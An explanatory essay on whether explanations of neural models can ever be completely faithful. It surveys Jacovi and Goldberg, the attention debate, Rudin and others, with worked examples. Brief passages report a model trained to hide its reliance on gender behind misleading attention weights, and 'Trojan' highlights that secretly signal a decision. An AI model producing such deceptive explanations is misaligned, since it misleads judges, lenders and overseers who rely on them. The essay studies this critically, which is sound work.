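# Can an Explanation of a Neural Model Ever Be Completely Faithful?

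## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

In AI research, the faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it describes the process by which a model reached its output. A completely faithful explanation would describe that process without errors or omissions. Doctors may use explanations to check a diagnosis, developers to find a fault, and banks to tell customers why they refused a loan. All of these uses go wrong if the explanation describes something the model did not do. Researchers disagree about whether complete faithfulness is possible for neural models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that nobody is ever likely to achieve it. A good deal of later work, some of it mathematical, bears on their claim.

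### What there is to explain

A neural model, or neural network, is a computer program that learns its task from examples. It consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. The result is a very long list of numbers that nobody chose, where a programmer would have written rules.

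Anyone who has a model's weights can repeat its whole calculation without knowing why it gave the answer it did. Camburu (2020) points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that one could explain any prediction by writing out every function the network applied to the input, but that this explanation would be useless to a human. Stacking many functions is a large part of why these networks work so well, but it also makes them hard to understand.

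The inside of a network is at least partly readable, though. In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that single neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated as a working hypothesis that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one language model (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage when the comparison was random text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

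Researchers can now say what many parts of a neural model do, but neither those descriptions nor the weights themselves explain how the parts together produced a particular answer. Many parts are at work at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost the same. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

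Explanations of these models come in several forms:

- A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. If a model reads "The movie was very good" and predicts 4 stars, an attribution in Camburu's example gives "good" a 3 and "very" a 1.
- A rationale picks out a subset of the input as the reason. For the same review it could be the two words "very" and "good", without scores.
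- A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, built a music recommender that picked songs using 100 decision trees (flow charts of simple questions), and explained it to some listeners with a single tree trained to imitate the hundred.
- A written explanation gives the reason in ordinary language. A model that has judged that a woman walking her dog in the park implies a person in the park might add that a woman is a person.
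- A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Asked for the price of 12 tickets at 15 euros with a tenth off, it might write that 12 times 15 is 180, that a tenth of this is 18, and only then answer 162.
- A circuit is a part of the network that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a particular behaviour. Anthropic (2025) describes looking first for features, the interpretable building blocks of the computation, and then for the circuits through which they interact. One circuit might consist of the units that register an opening bracket and the units that later produce the closing one.

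The errors an explanation can contain depend on its claims, which vary a lot between these forms. The rationale "very, good" is a claim about which words mattered. It includes nothing about how the model combined them, so it can't be wrong or informative about that.

### Faithful and convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly asked their field to stop confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of over 110 methods, illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If people were instead asked which words they would base their own answer on, and were then given those words as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing even though it had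 nothing to do with the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with recidivism prediction, where a model estimates whether a defendant will offend again. A judge sees the estimate with an explanation and believes the explanation describes how the model reached it. Suppose, to fill in the details, that the explanation cites earlier convictions but the model relied heavily on the defendant's postcode. The judge has no reason to object, because earlier convictions are what a judge would expect to see, whereas a strange explanation would at least have prompted a question. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

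Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little "attention" on words such as "he" and "she", although its predictions still depended on gender. Many people read attention weights, which are numbers inside the model, as a measure of importance, and anyone who did so here would have mistaken a biased model for a fair one. Faithfulness also matters legally when lenders in the United States refuse a loan. They must give the applicant their principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read both the wording and the purpose of the law as requiring those reasons to match the real basis of the decision.

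Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even an explanation that improves people's decisions can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used.

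An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to interpret. If an attribution for a film review puts all the weight on "the" and "a", the attribution may be wrong, or the model may rely on those words because of some accident in its training data. Lyu and colleagues list both possibilities, and examining the explanation more closely will not show which is correct.

### Faithful and true

An explanation can be faithful even when the model's prediction is wrong. If a model classifies the review "not good at all" as positive because of the word "good", a faithful explanation cites "good". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers on explaining models, distinguishes the descriptive accuracy of an explanation from the predictive accuracy of the model.

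It is easier to confuse faithfulness with truth about the world. Camburu describes a well-known case in which neural networks were much better than older methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often because hospitals, knowing that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, treated them faster. If a model learned this pattern, a faithful explanation of its output would list asthma as a reason to expect survival. The explanation would be correct about the model, and the model's predictions might be correct for those hospitals, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be badly mistaken.

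Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that no improvement in either the model or the explanation closes the gap between explaining a model and explaining what it predicts. Checking the model means comparing its predictions with what happened, and checking the explanation means comparing it with the model. Neither check compares the model's workings with those of the thing it predicts, so a perfect explanation of a model that perfectly predicts a disease could still leave the causes of the disease unknown. This seems right, and it limits what anyone should demand of faithfulness, which is only a relation between an explanation and a model.

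Another concept close to faithfulness is fidelity, which is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. Two programs can give the same output for every input and still work differently. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list through quite different steps. A surrogate with perfect fidelity may therefore still misrepresent the process by which the model reaches its outputs.

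The field has not agreed on a formal definition of faithfulness, so researchers who need to measure it use testable conditions instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) says a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that attribution scores predict, within a set tolerance, the effect of altering the input or the model's internal state, and that training has prepared the model for such alterations. Both conditions are sensible but looser than complete faithfulness, because an observer can predict well from an explanation that is wrong about the process, and a tolerance above zero allows some error.

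### What an explanation covers and where it comes from

A local explanation covers one output, such as the decision to refuse an applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Camburu's example of a global explanation is a decision tree trained to reproduce a whole neural network. A global explanation implies a local one for every input. But Camburu doubts that a readable model can capture all the irregularities of a highly non-linear one, so local explanations derived from the readable model may be wrong in particular cases.

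Explanations also differ in origin. A post hoc explanation comes after training, for a model that nobody designed to be explained. The alternative is to build a model that is interpretable by design. A short scoring sheet is the plainest case, because there the model and its explanation are the same object. More ambitious designs keep the neural network but constrain it. In one that Camburu describes, a first part selects some words from the text and a second part makes the prediction from those words alone. This settles which words the second part saw. It does not settle how it used them, or why the first part chose them. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other, and they point out that people once said the same of attention. (How much of the model a method may use, from its inputs and outputs alone up to every weight,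 is a separate matter.)

### Two questions, and three meanings of "complete"

Whether an explanation can be completely faithful is really two questions. The first is whether there could be a completely faithful explanation that people can also understand. If people didn't have to understand it, a full copy of the model would qualify, because it leaves nothing out. The second is whether anyone could show that a given explanation is completely faithful.

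Whether a model has a completely faithful explanation and whether anyone could prove that an explanation is completely faithful are questions whose answers may differ. Somebody could write down such an explanation by luck and have no way to prove it. A proof that no such explanation exists for some model would answer both questions for that model, whereas finding a fault in one explanation rules out only that explanation.

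*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers must rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Anyone who has the weights can observe every number in the calculation, but cannot directly observe whether a statement like "the model relied on her income" correctly describes those numbers, which is what the tests are meant to assess. Lyu and colleagues add that many of the tests check only necessary conditions, so an explanation that fails one is unfaithful, but one that passes them all may be unfaithful too.

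"Complete" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that the explanation contains no false statement, that it leaves nothing out, or that it is correct on every input. Kulesza and colleagues took the first two meanings from formal logic, where they are called soundness and completeness, and varied them separately in their music recommender. Describing one simple tree instead of the hundred trees made the explanation less sound, because that tree had not picked the songs. The recommender also used 15 "neighbours", people with taste similar to the listener's. Showing only five of them made the explanation less complete, although everything in it was true.

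It can matter a good deal whether an explanation is false or only incomplete. Suppose a hint in the question swayed a language model's answer, but the model's chain of thought does not mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a complete one would have to mirror the decision process step for step, and developers do not train current models to write that. The chain fails the strict standard either way. But a reader who knows that an explanation is true but partial can still use it with care, while a false one is much less useful.

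Correctness on every input is a different kind of requirement. Kulesza and colleagues' single tree could agree with the hundred trees on every song in one person's playlist and then disagree with them on the next song. This problem hardly arises for a local explanation, which has only one output to get right. A global explanation, or a method that promises faithful explanations in general, has to be right for every input the model could ever receive. Complete faithfulness requires meeting all three requirements, but only for what the explanation is supposed to cover. A rationale for a film review is not at fault for omitting the arithmetic of the twelfth layer, because nobody offered it as an account of that arithmetic.

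### A loan rule small enough to check

With a real network it is hard to say what the correct explanation would have been. A toy case avoids the problem. Suppose a lender's model follows this rule:

approve if (steady income AND no past default) OR guarantor

A guarantor is someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. Each of the three conditions either holds or fails, so there are eight possible combinations.

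| Steady income | No past default | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The table lists only outputs, and a different procedure could produce the same eight outputs. In this example, we stipulate that the model reaches them by following the rule as written. We want to explain the approval of the applicant in the top row, who has a steady income, no past default and a guarantor.

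## Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that strict faithfulness is out of reach

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan decision by comparing it with the rule. Nobody has such a rule for a real network, so researchers need another standard for testing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the standards in use in 2020 and found three assumptions behind them. They also noticed that researchers who ran these tests tended to show that a method was not faithful, and they expected this to continue as long as researchers required strict faithfulness.

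### Why people cannot supply the answers

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out the simplest standard, a collection of correct explanations written by people, in two of their guidelines. One excludes human judgement of explanations because it measures only how convincing they are. The other excludes gold labels, which are answers that people have marked as correct. A test that relies on gold labels favours explanations of what the model should have done, but a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

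Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed how far a model can depart from what people would do. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% of them right. Then they deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and the options. The model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, mostly with little loss of confidence. People asked to mark the important words would surely mark the question. If the model made little use of it, a faithful explanation would give it little weight, and a comparison with the human marks would count that as a fault. (An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the question when it was there, but with this many unchanged answers it probably often did.)

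Ju and colleagues think that agreement with people has some value. If a method never uses human markings and still reproduces them, it has probably picked up something from the model. But disagreement with people is no evidence against a method.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Without human answers, a test has to start from an assumption about how faithful explanations behave. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three such assumptions that researchers were using, without endorsing them.

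The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One corollary is that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. A researcher can test a method by training a second model to copy the first one's predictions and then comparing the explanations. But in the loan example, a second program could look up each applicant in the eight-row table instead of applying the rule. A method that described the first program as a rule and the second as a lookup would be correct about both, yet unfaithful according to the corollary.

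Another corollary of the model assumption is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Fidelity tests rely on this, as does forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and try to guess the model's output. This corollary is much safer because it needs only the undisputed half of the assumption, that the same process gives the same output.

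The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Kindermans and colleagues, for instance, added a constant to every input and checked whether the explanation changed while the decision stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They changed fewer than 10% of the words on average, which lowered the rank correlation between the old and new attribution scores by over 20%, and concluded that two popular methods were fragile.

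Ju and colleagues object that the model's reasoning may have changed even when its output has not. An unchanged output is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since a model that chose between two classes at random would repeat its answer half the time. The loan program can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Suppose it checks income and past defaults first, and stops if both are in order. It approves the top-row applicant without looking at the guarantor. If that applicant had a past default and nothing else changed, the program would approve because of the guarantor.

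The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Its corollary is that, under certain circumstances, heat maps, which colour the words of a text by their importance scores, can be faithful. Erasure tests also rely on the linearity assumption. The tester deletes the words with the highest scores and expects the decision to change, or deletes those with the lowest scores and expects it to stay the same. The top-row applicant is still approved when any single condition is deleted, because the guarantor alone is enough, and so are income and a clean record together. A tester who erased one condition at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

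### The dispute over attention

Much of the evidence available to Jacovi and Goldberg came from a dispute about attention. In the models studied, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention component gives each hidden state a weight, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights showed how important each word was, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. To check the agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input) and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is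 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. On posts about baseball and hockey, all the averages were below 0.15.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that handles each word separately, the correlation with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the recurrent network caused much of the earlier mismatch. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that such a network can mix information from several words or move it from one position to another. A large weight on the state for "was" therefore does not necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

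Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights. They shuffled them 100 times for each text, and they also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found very different ones. In one negative review, the original weights pointed to "waste" and the new ones to "was", and the model gave effectively the same output with both. The main exception was when a model had decided from hospital notes that a patient was diabetic. Changing the attention weights did change that prediction, perhaps because a few words in such notes are decisive.

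Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown a model that would produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them from outside the model, separately for each text, after the rest of the model had been trained with the original attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

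They ran four tests of their own. The first gave every word the same weight, to see whether the models needed attention. This lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, by only 0.004 on a news dataset, compared with 0.069 on the diabetes task. They dropped the two news datasets because attention that a model barely needs is a poor test case. Next they trained eight models from different random starting points. On the diabetes task, attention for negative cases already varied a great deal between these models, so the alternative weights found there were less impressive.

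In the third test they successfully trained complete "adversarial" models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. On IMDB one such model scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention was clearly different, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had produced text by text. In the fourth test they gave various sets of attention weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation, and measured its performance. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, and the anemia and diabetes tasks use hospital notes.

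| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were not arbitrary. They helped a different model on all four tasks, while the adversarial weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. This shows that the original attention picked out words that are useful for the task, but it doesn't show how the original model used them. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought their adversarial models were a reason for caution for anyone hoping to get one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

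In Jacovi and Goldberg's reading, Jain and Wallace rely on the prediction assumption, while Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the model assumption. Under the model assumption, an adversarial model that makes the same predictions with different attention shows that attention is not faithful. But the adversarial model has different internal weights, and its attention was mostly a bad guide for the simple model, so it may well reason differently from the original. In that case, each attention map could be correct about its own model.

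Experiments alone could not settle whether attention can serve as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), cautioned against a one-size-fits-all view of attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments. Naim and Asher, in *On explaining with attention matrices* (2024), argued that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation were incorrect, at least for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

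### Why the tests can refute but not confirm

A single counterexample shows that a method is not faithful on every input, but to confirm that it is, a tester would have to check every input. The loan rule has only eight possible inputs. The SST models of Jain and Wallace have a vocabulary of 16,175 words, and the average sentence has 19 words, so there are 16,175^19, or about 10^80, possible inputs of that length. Most are gibberish, but the model would still classify them. Under the model assumption, the task is even harder, because the tester would have to compare the explanations of every possible model that makes the same predictions. Even then, the result would hold only if the assumption itself was true.

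In principle, somebody might prove an explanation correct from the structure of the model without checking every case, as mathematicians do when they prove things about all even numbers. The tests that Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed do not provide such proofs.

### The argument step by step

Jacovi and Goldberg's case against strict faithfulness takes up only a few sentences. Written out as premises, it runs:

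1. An explanation is an approximation of the model's reasoning process.
2. An approximation loses information.
3. By the pigeonhole principle, there will be inputs on which the explanation deviates from the reasoning.
4. Nobody can say in advance which models or decisions map onto concepts that people can read, so nobody can ignore these deviations.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is a bar that "will not be overcome soon, if at all", and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that people will likely never find. They cite many experiments in which networks behaved strangely because the boundaries between their classes are complicated.

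This is a forecast, but later authors have sometimes described it as if it were proven. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) says Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that an accurate account of the model's reasoning is "impossible to satisfy fully". Jacovi and Goldberg wrote "nearly impossible", and they were referring to the three assumptions. Ju and colleagues used "unicorn" to describe a strictly accurate test of attribution scores, which might not exist even if completely faithful explanations did.

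**Is every explanation an approximation?** A decision tree trained to imitate a network is one. A statement of the loan rule is not, because it describes the loan model exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg give no argument for premise 1, and presumably they have in mind readable explanations of models that are not themselves readable. In that case the premise depends on a further claim, that no readable description of such a model could be exact. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued along similar lines that a completely faithful explanation would simply be the model.)

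Losing information doesn't necessarily make an explanation wrong, as the music recommender's shortened list of neighbours showed. "A guarantor is enough for approval" also leaves out income and past defaults but is true of the loan model, whereas "the model looks only at guarantors" is false. Premise 2 is correct, but it counts only against explanations that are supposed to cover the whole reasoning process.

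The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. The loan model has three yes-or-no conditions, so there are eight kinds of applicant. A rule can approve or refuse each kind, which makes 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Suppose every explanation must be a points sheet, which assigns each condition a number of points, possibly negative, and the lender approves applicants whose total reaches a threshold. Such sheets can produce only 104 of the 256 rules, so the other 152 have no exact explanation in this format.

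One of the 152 is "approve applicants who have a steady income or a guarantor, but not both". Applicants with a past default get no points for their record. Those with neither income nor guarantor score 0, and the sheet must refuse them, so the threshold is above 0. Income alone must reach the threshold, and so must a guarantor alone. But then applicants with both score at least twice the threshold, so the sheet wrongly approves them.

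The count proves that the format fails for some rules, but not that it fails for any particular model. The format succeeds for the model in the example, where a sheet with 1 point for income, 1 for no past default, 2 for a guarantor and a threshold of 2 gives the right decision in all eight rows. The sheet still misdescribes the process, since the model doesn't add anything up. If we count processes instead of rules, there are even more things to explain, because many different programs can carry out the same rule. But this too proves only that some program will lack an exact explanation, and it may not be the one that somebody wants explained.

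The shortage becomes extreme with more inputs. With ten yes-or-no conditions, the number of possible rules is 309 digits long, and nearly all of those rules have no reasonably short description. Later proofs about program length make this point precise. But training does not pick a rule at random, so a network that has learned something regular could be among the few with a short description, though we can't determine this by counting.

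Premise 3 is also about inputs, and the inference from a shared explanation to an error is even weaker for them. If an explanation may only name the condition or conditions that were enough for approval, then the applicants in the third, fifth and seventh rows of the table all get the same explanation, that the guarantor was enough. This is true of all three, although they differ in income and record. A shared explanation leads to an error only when it makes a claim about something in which the inputs differ.

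**Could anyone know which errors are harmless?** Premise 4 concerns what researchers can know. They have no set of decisions with known correct explanations, for the same reason that they can't use human gold labels. This makes it hard to show that an explanation is completely faithful, but it is no reason to think that none exists. The 2026 work on single neurons weakens the premise somewhat, but finding a concept for a neuron doesn't provide one for a decision. Descriptions of neurons that are usually right also leave the kind of error that Jacovi and Goldberg say nobody can ignore. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also from 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

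The argument is therefore much stronger against methods than against single explanations. If a method claims to describe models fully, but its explanations are all much simpler than those models, it will be inexact for some of them. Most of the evidence that Jacovi and Goldberg cite shows that a general method fails somewhere. They allow that a method could be faithful enough for some models, tasks or inputs, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) does.

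### What people take an explanation to claim

Later in 2020, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg called the faithfulness requirement itself "vague and incomplete". Their main example is the two-part design that Camburu also describes, in which a selector highlights words and a predictor sees only those words. The field accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg show that a highlight can meet this standard without giving readers any useful information.

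For example, the selector could make the decision itself and signal it by highlighting words near the beginning for a positive review and near the end for a negative one. The predictor could then infer the decision from the position of the words without using their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether real systems contained such a signal, they trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from the highlighting pattern alone. On IMDB reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69.1% of the time for one design and 54.2% for another. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the pattern, but nothing in the design prevents it.

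Their other case is an imagined review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer was "only disappointed" that the film was so short. Suppose the selector has learned that the word "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. It classifies the review as negative for that reason but passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which also outputs "negative". The highlight correctly shows the predictor's input, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of the disappointment.

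Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read a causal story into an explanation, and that the story may not match the model. Some readers will think the highlighted words are a summary, chosen first and then used to make the decision, while others will think the decision came first and the words are evidence for it. The two-part design does not guarantee that either story is true. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations to be "aligned" as well, meaning that the causal story people take from an explanation should be true of the model.

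They also suggest a design that does this. The model first makes its prediction from the whole text, then a selector picks out some words, and the system checks that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. The highlight means only that these words are enough for this prediction, and the check shows whether that is true. This falls far short of describing the whole reasoning process, but it is exact about the part it covers.

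Shanklin and colleagues go further, arguing that an explanation's accuracy can be judged only if it makes a definite claim, which neither rationales nor attribution scores do. The scores could be read as predicting how the output will change if the input does, as ranking the inputs by importance, or as just picking out the top few. For the loan applicant in the top row, the rationale "guarantor" could mean that the guarantor was enough for approval, which is true, or that approval depended on the guarantor, which is false because the applicant's income and record would have been enough.

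## Whether people could understand a description of the whole decision process

Jacovi and Goldberg's first premise, that every explanation is an approximation, depends on the claim that no readable description of a neural model could be exact. The usual argument for this claim is that a neural model does far more than people can take in.

### Exact or usable

A completely faithful account of how a model reached an output would have to include every operation, which would make it too long for anyone to use. Any account short enough to use must therefore omit some of what the model did.

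Camburu's example of writing out every function the network applied illustrates the first half of this dilemma. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and points out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

Tim Miller, who studied how people explain things to each other, found that an effective explanation selects one or two causes from what may be an infinite number. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) draw on his work in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. They add that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less closely, a trade-off they consider necessary. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects explanations to leave out more as models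 grow, because readers can't absorb much more information than they do now.

Miller's finding, though, is about what people want from an explanation, not how much they could understand. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee explains that he was late because his bus was cancelled and he had to walk. His listeners don't want more detail, but they could follow it if they had a reason to. Mathematicians spend weeks studying a long proof, and nobody would summarise what they learn as one or two causes.

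The two halves of the dilemma also don't cover every case, because an account can be much shorter than the list of operations without omitting any of them. "Repeat this step 1,000 times" describes a thousand steps exactly. Sarkar's claim that anything short of a complete listing of the model's parameters (its weights) and activations (the numbers its units produce) loses information is true only if the listing has no such patterns. So the dilemma applies to a neural network only if its calculation is too irregular for a brief, exact description. Such a description would also have to make sense to people. A zip file is an exact, shorter version of a document, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, it is not obviously any easier to understand.

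### Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would be the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, put it more bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." She wanted courts and hospitals to use models that people can read in the first place. The explanations she had in mind were surrogates for a black box, which she defined as a model that is either secret or too complicated for any human to comprehend. With its last step spelled out, her argument is:

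1. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original model.
2. Nobody would then need the original, only the explanation.
3. The original would therefore have been interpretable.
4. So a black box cannot have a completely faithful explanation.

This doesn't work for secret models. If a bank keeps a short scoring sheet secret, the sheet itself is a perfect explanation, and the bank could publish it.

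Two descriptions of a complicated model can be equal in the sense that they compute the same thing, even if one is much easier to read. With thirty yes-or-no conditions instead of three, a table of loan decisions would have over a billion rows, while a rule that gives the same decisions might still fit on one line. In step 3, Rudin grants that a model with such a readable equivalent would count as interpretable. But that makes the conclusion true by definition, since a model with a readable, exact explanation is not a black box in her sense. Whether a particular neural network is a black box in that sense remains an open question.

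A clearer rewriting of a model would have to preserve its steps as well as its outputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than race itself. Her argument does not rule out a rewriting that preserves the model's steps while naming the variables, grouping operations that do one job together, and removing parts that never affect the output.

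Step 2 is doubtful as well. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) repeats the claim that explanations are necessarily wrong, but it also lists things that even an interpretable model does not show, including which training examples influenced it most and how an input would have to change to get a different output. So people who could read the model would still want some things explained.

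Rudin's argument hardly applies to explanations of single decisions. One version of the loan program checks income and past defaults first and stops if both are in order. For the applicant in the top row, the whole process is "steady income: yes; past default: none; approve". This explains that decision exactly and completely, but it does not equal the model, because it leaves out what the program does with guarantors. Neural networks seldom skip steps in this way. In a standard network, nearly every weight takes part in every output, and a language model uses the same weights again for each token. A full trace of one decision is therefore at least as long as the list of weights, so explanations of single decisions still face the dilemma.

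### How long the reading would take

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) accept that a published model's code and weights are a complete explanation of it, but ask whether anyone could read them. They raise the question as background to a theorem about the length of exact explanations. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or roughly 4 billion bits in a year of reading without sleep. The sizes in the first three rows below come from their paper. The last row and the reading times follow by simple arithmetic.

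| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Years of non-stop reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 | 16 billion | 4 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 28 billion | 7 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 56 billion | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 8,000 billion | 2,000 |

Memory is a much tighter limit. The record for reciting pi, whose digits have no pattern to aid memory, is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, has about 240,000 times as many bits. Suzuki and Wang call a model of this size extremely small by 2026 standards.

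These figures show that people can't understand a model by reading its weights, but they are a poor measure of how much there is to understand. The second and third rows of the table could be the same model, and storing its numbers less precisely would halve the figure without making the model half as hard to understand. The assumed reading speed is also too high, because it counts about seven bits for each letter, while English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit of information. Weights are much less predictable, so at the rate people actually take in information, reading them would take closer to a century than 14 years.

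On the other hand, a network may have far more weights than its task requires. Sarkar cites the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task equally well on its own. If we built the loan rule into a network with a million weights, one line would still describe what the network does.

A small number of weights does not guarantee understanding either. A January 2026 post introduced AlgZoo as a collection of "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", although anyone could read that many numbers in a few minutes.

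The relevant length is that of the shortest exact description in terms people can follow, and the weights give only an upper limit on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not grow with the number of possible inputs. If its length in words were the square root of the number of parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model would need about 84,000 words, the length of an ordinary book. Nobody has shown that such a book could be written for a large language model.

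### What counts as the decision process

The length of a complete description also depends on what it is supposed to describe. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks:

- The computational level is about what the machine computes and why. For the loan program, the eight-row table gives the "what".
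- The algorithmic level is about the steps it takes and how it represents information. The loan program checks income, then past defaults, then, if it still needs to, the guarantor.
- The implementation level is about how the hardware carries out those steps. For a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi include the multiplications by the weights here.

Researchers know practically everything about a network at the implementation level, but they mostly don't know what algorithm it runs. A description of the algorithm can be complete without mentioning the hardware, and perhaps without mentioning individual weights. Sarkar compares this with fluid dynamics, where equations describe how water flows without describing its particles.

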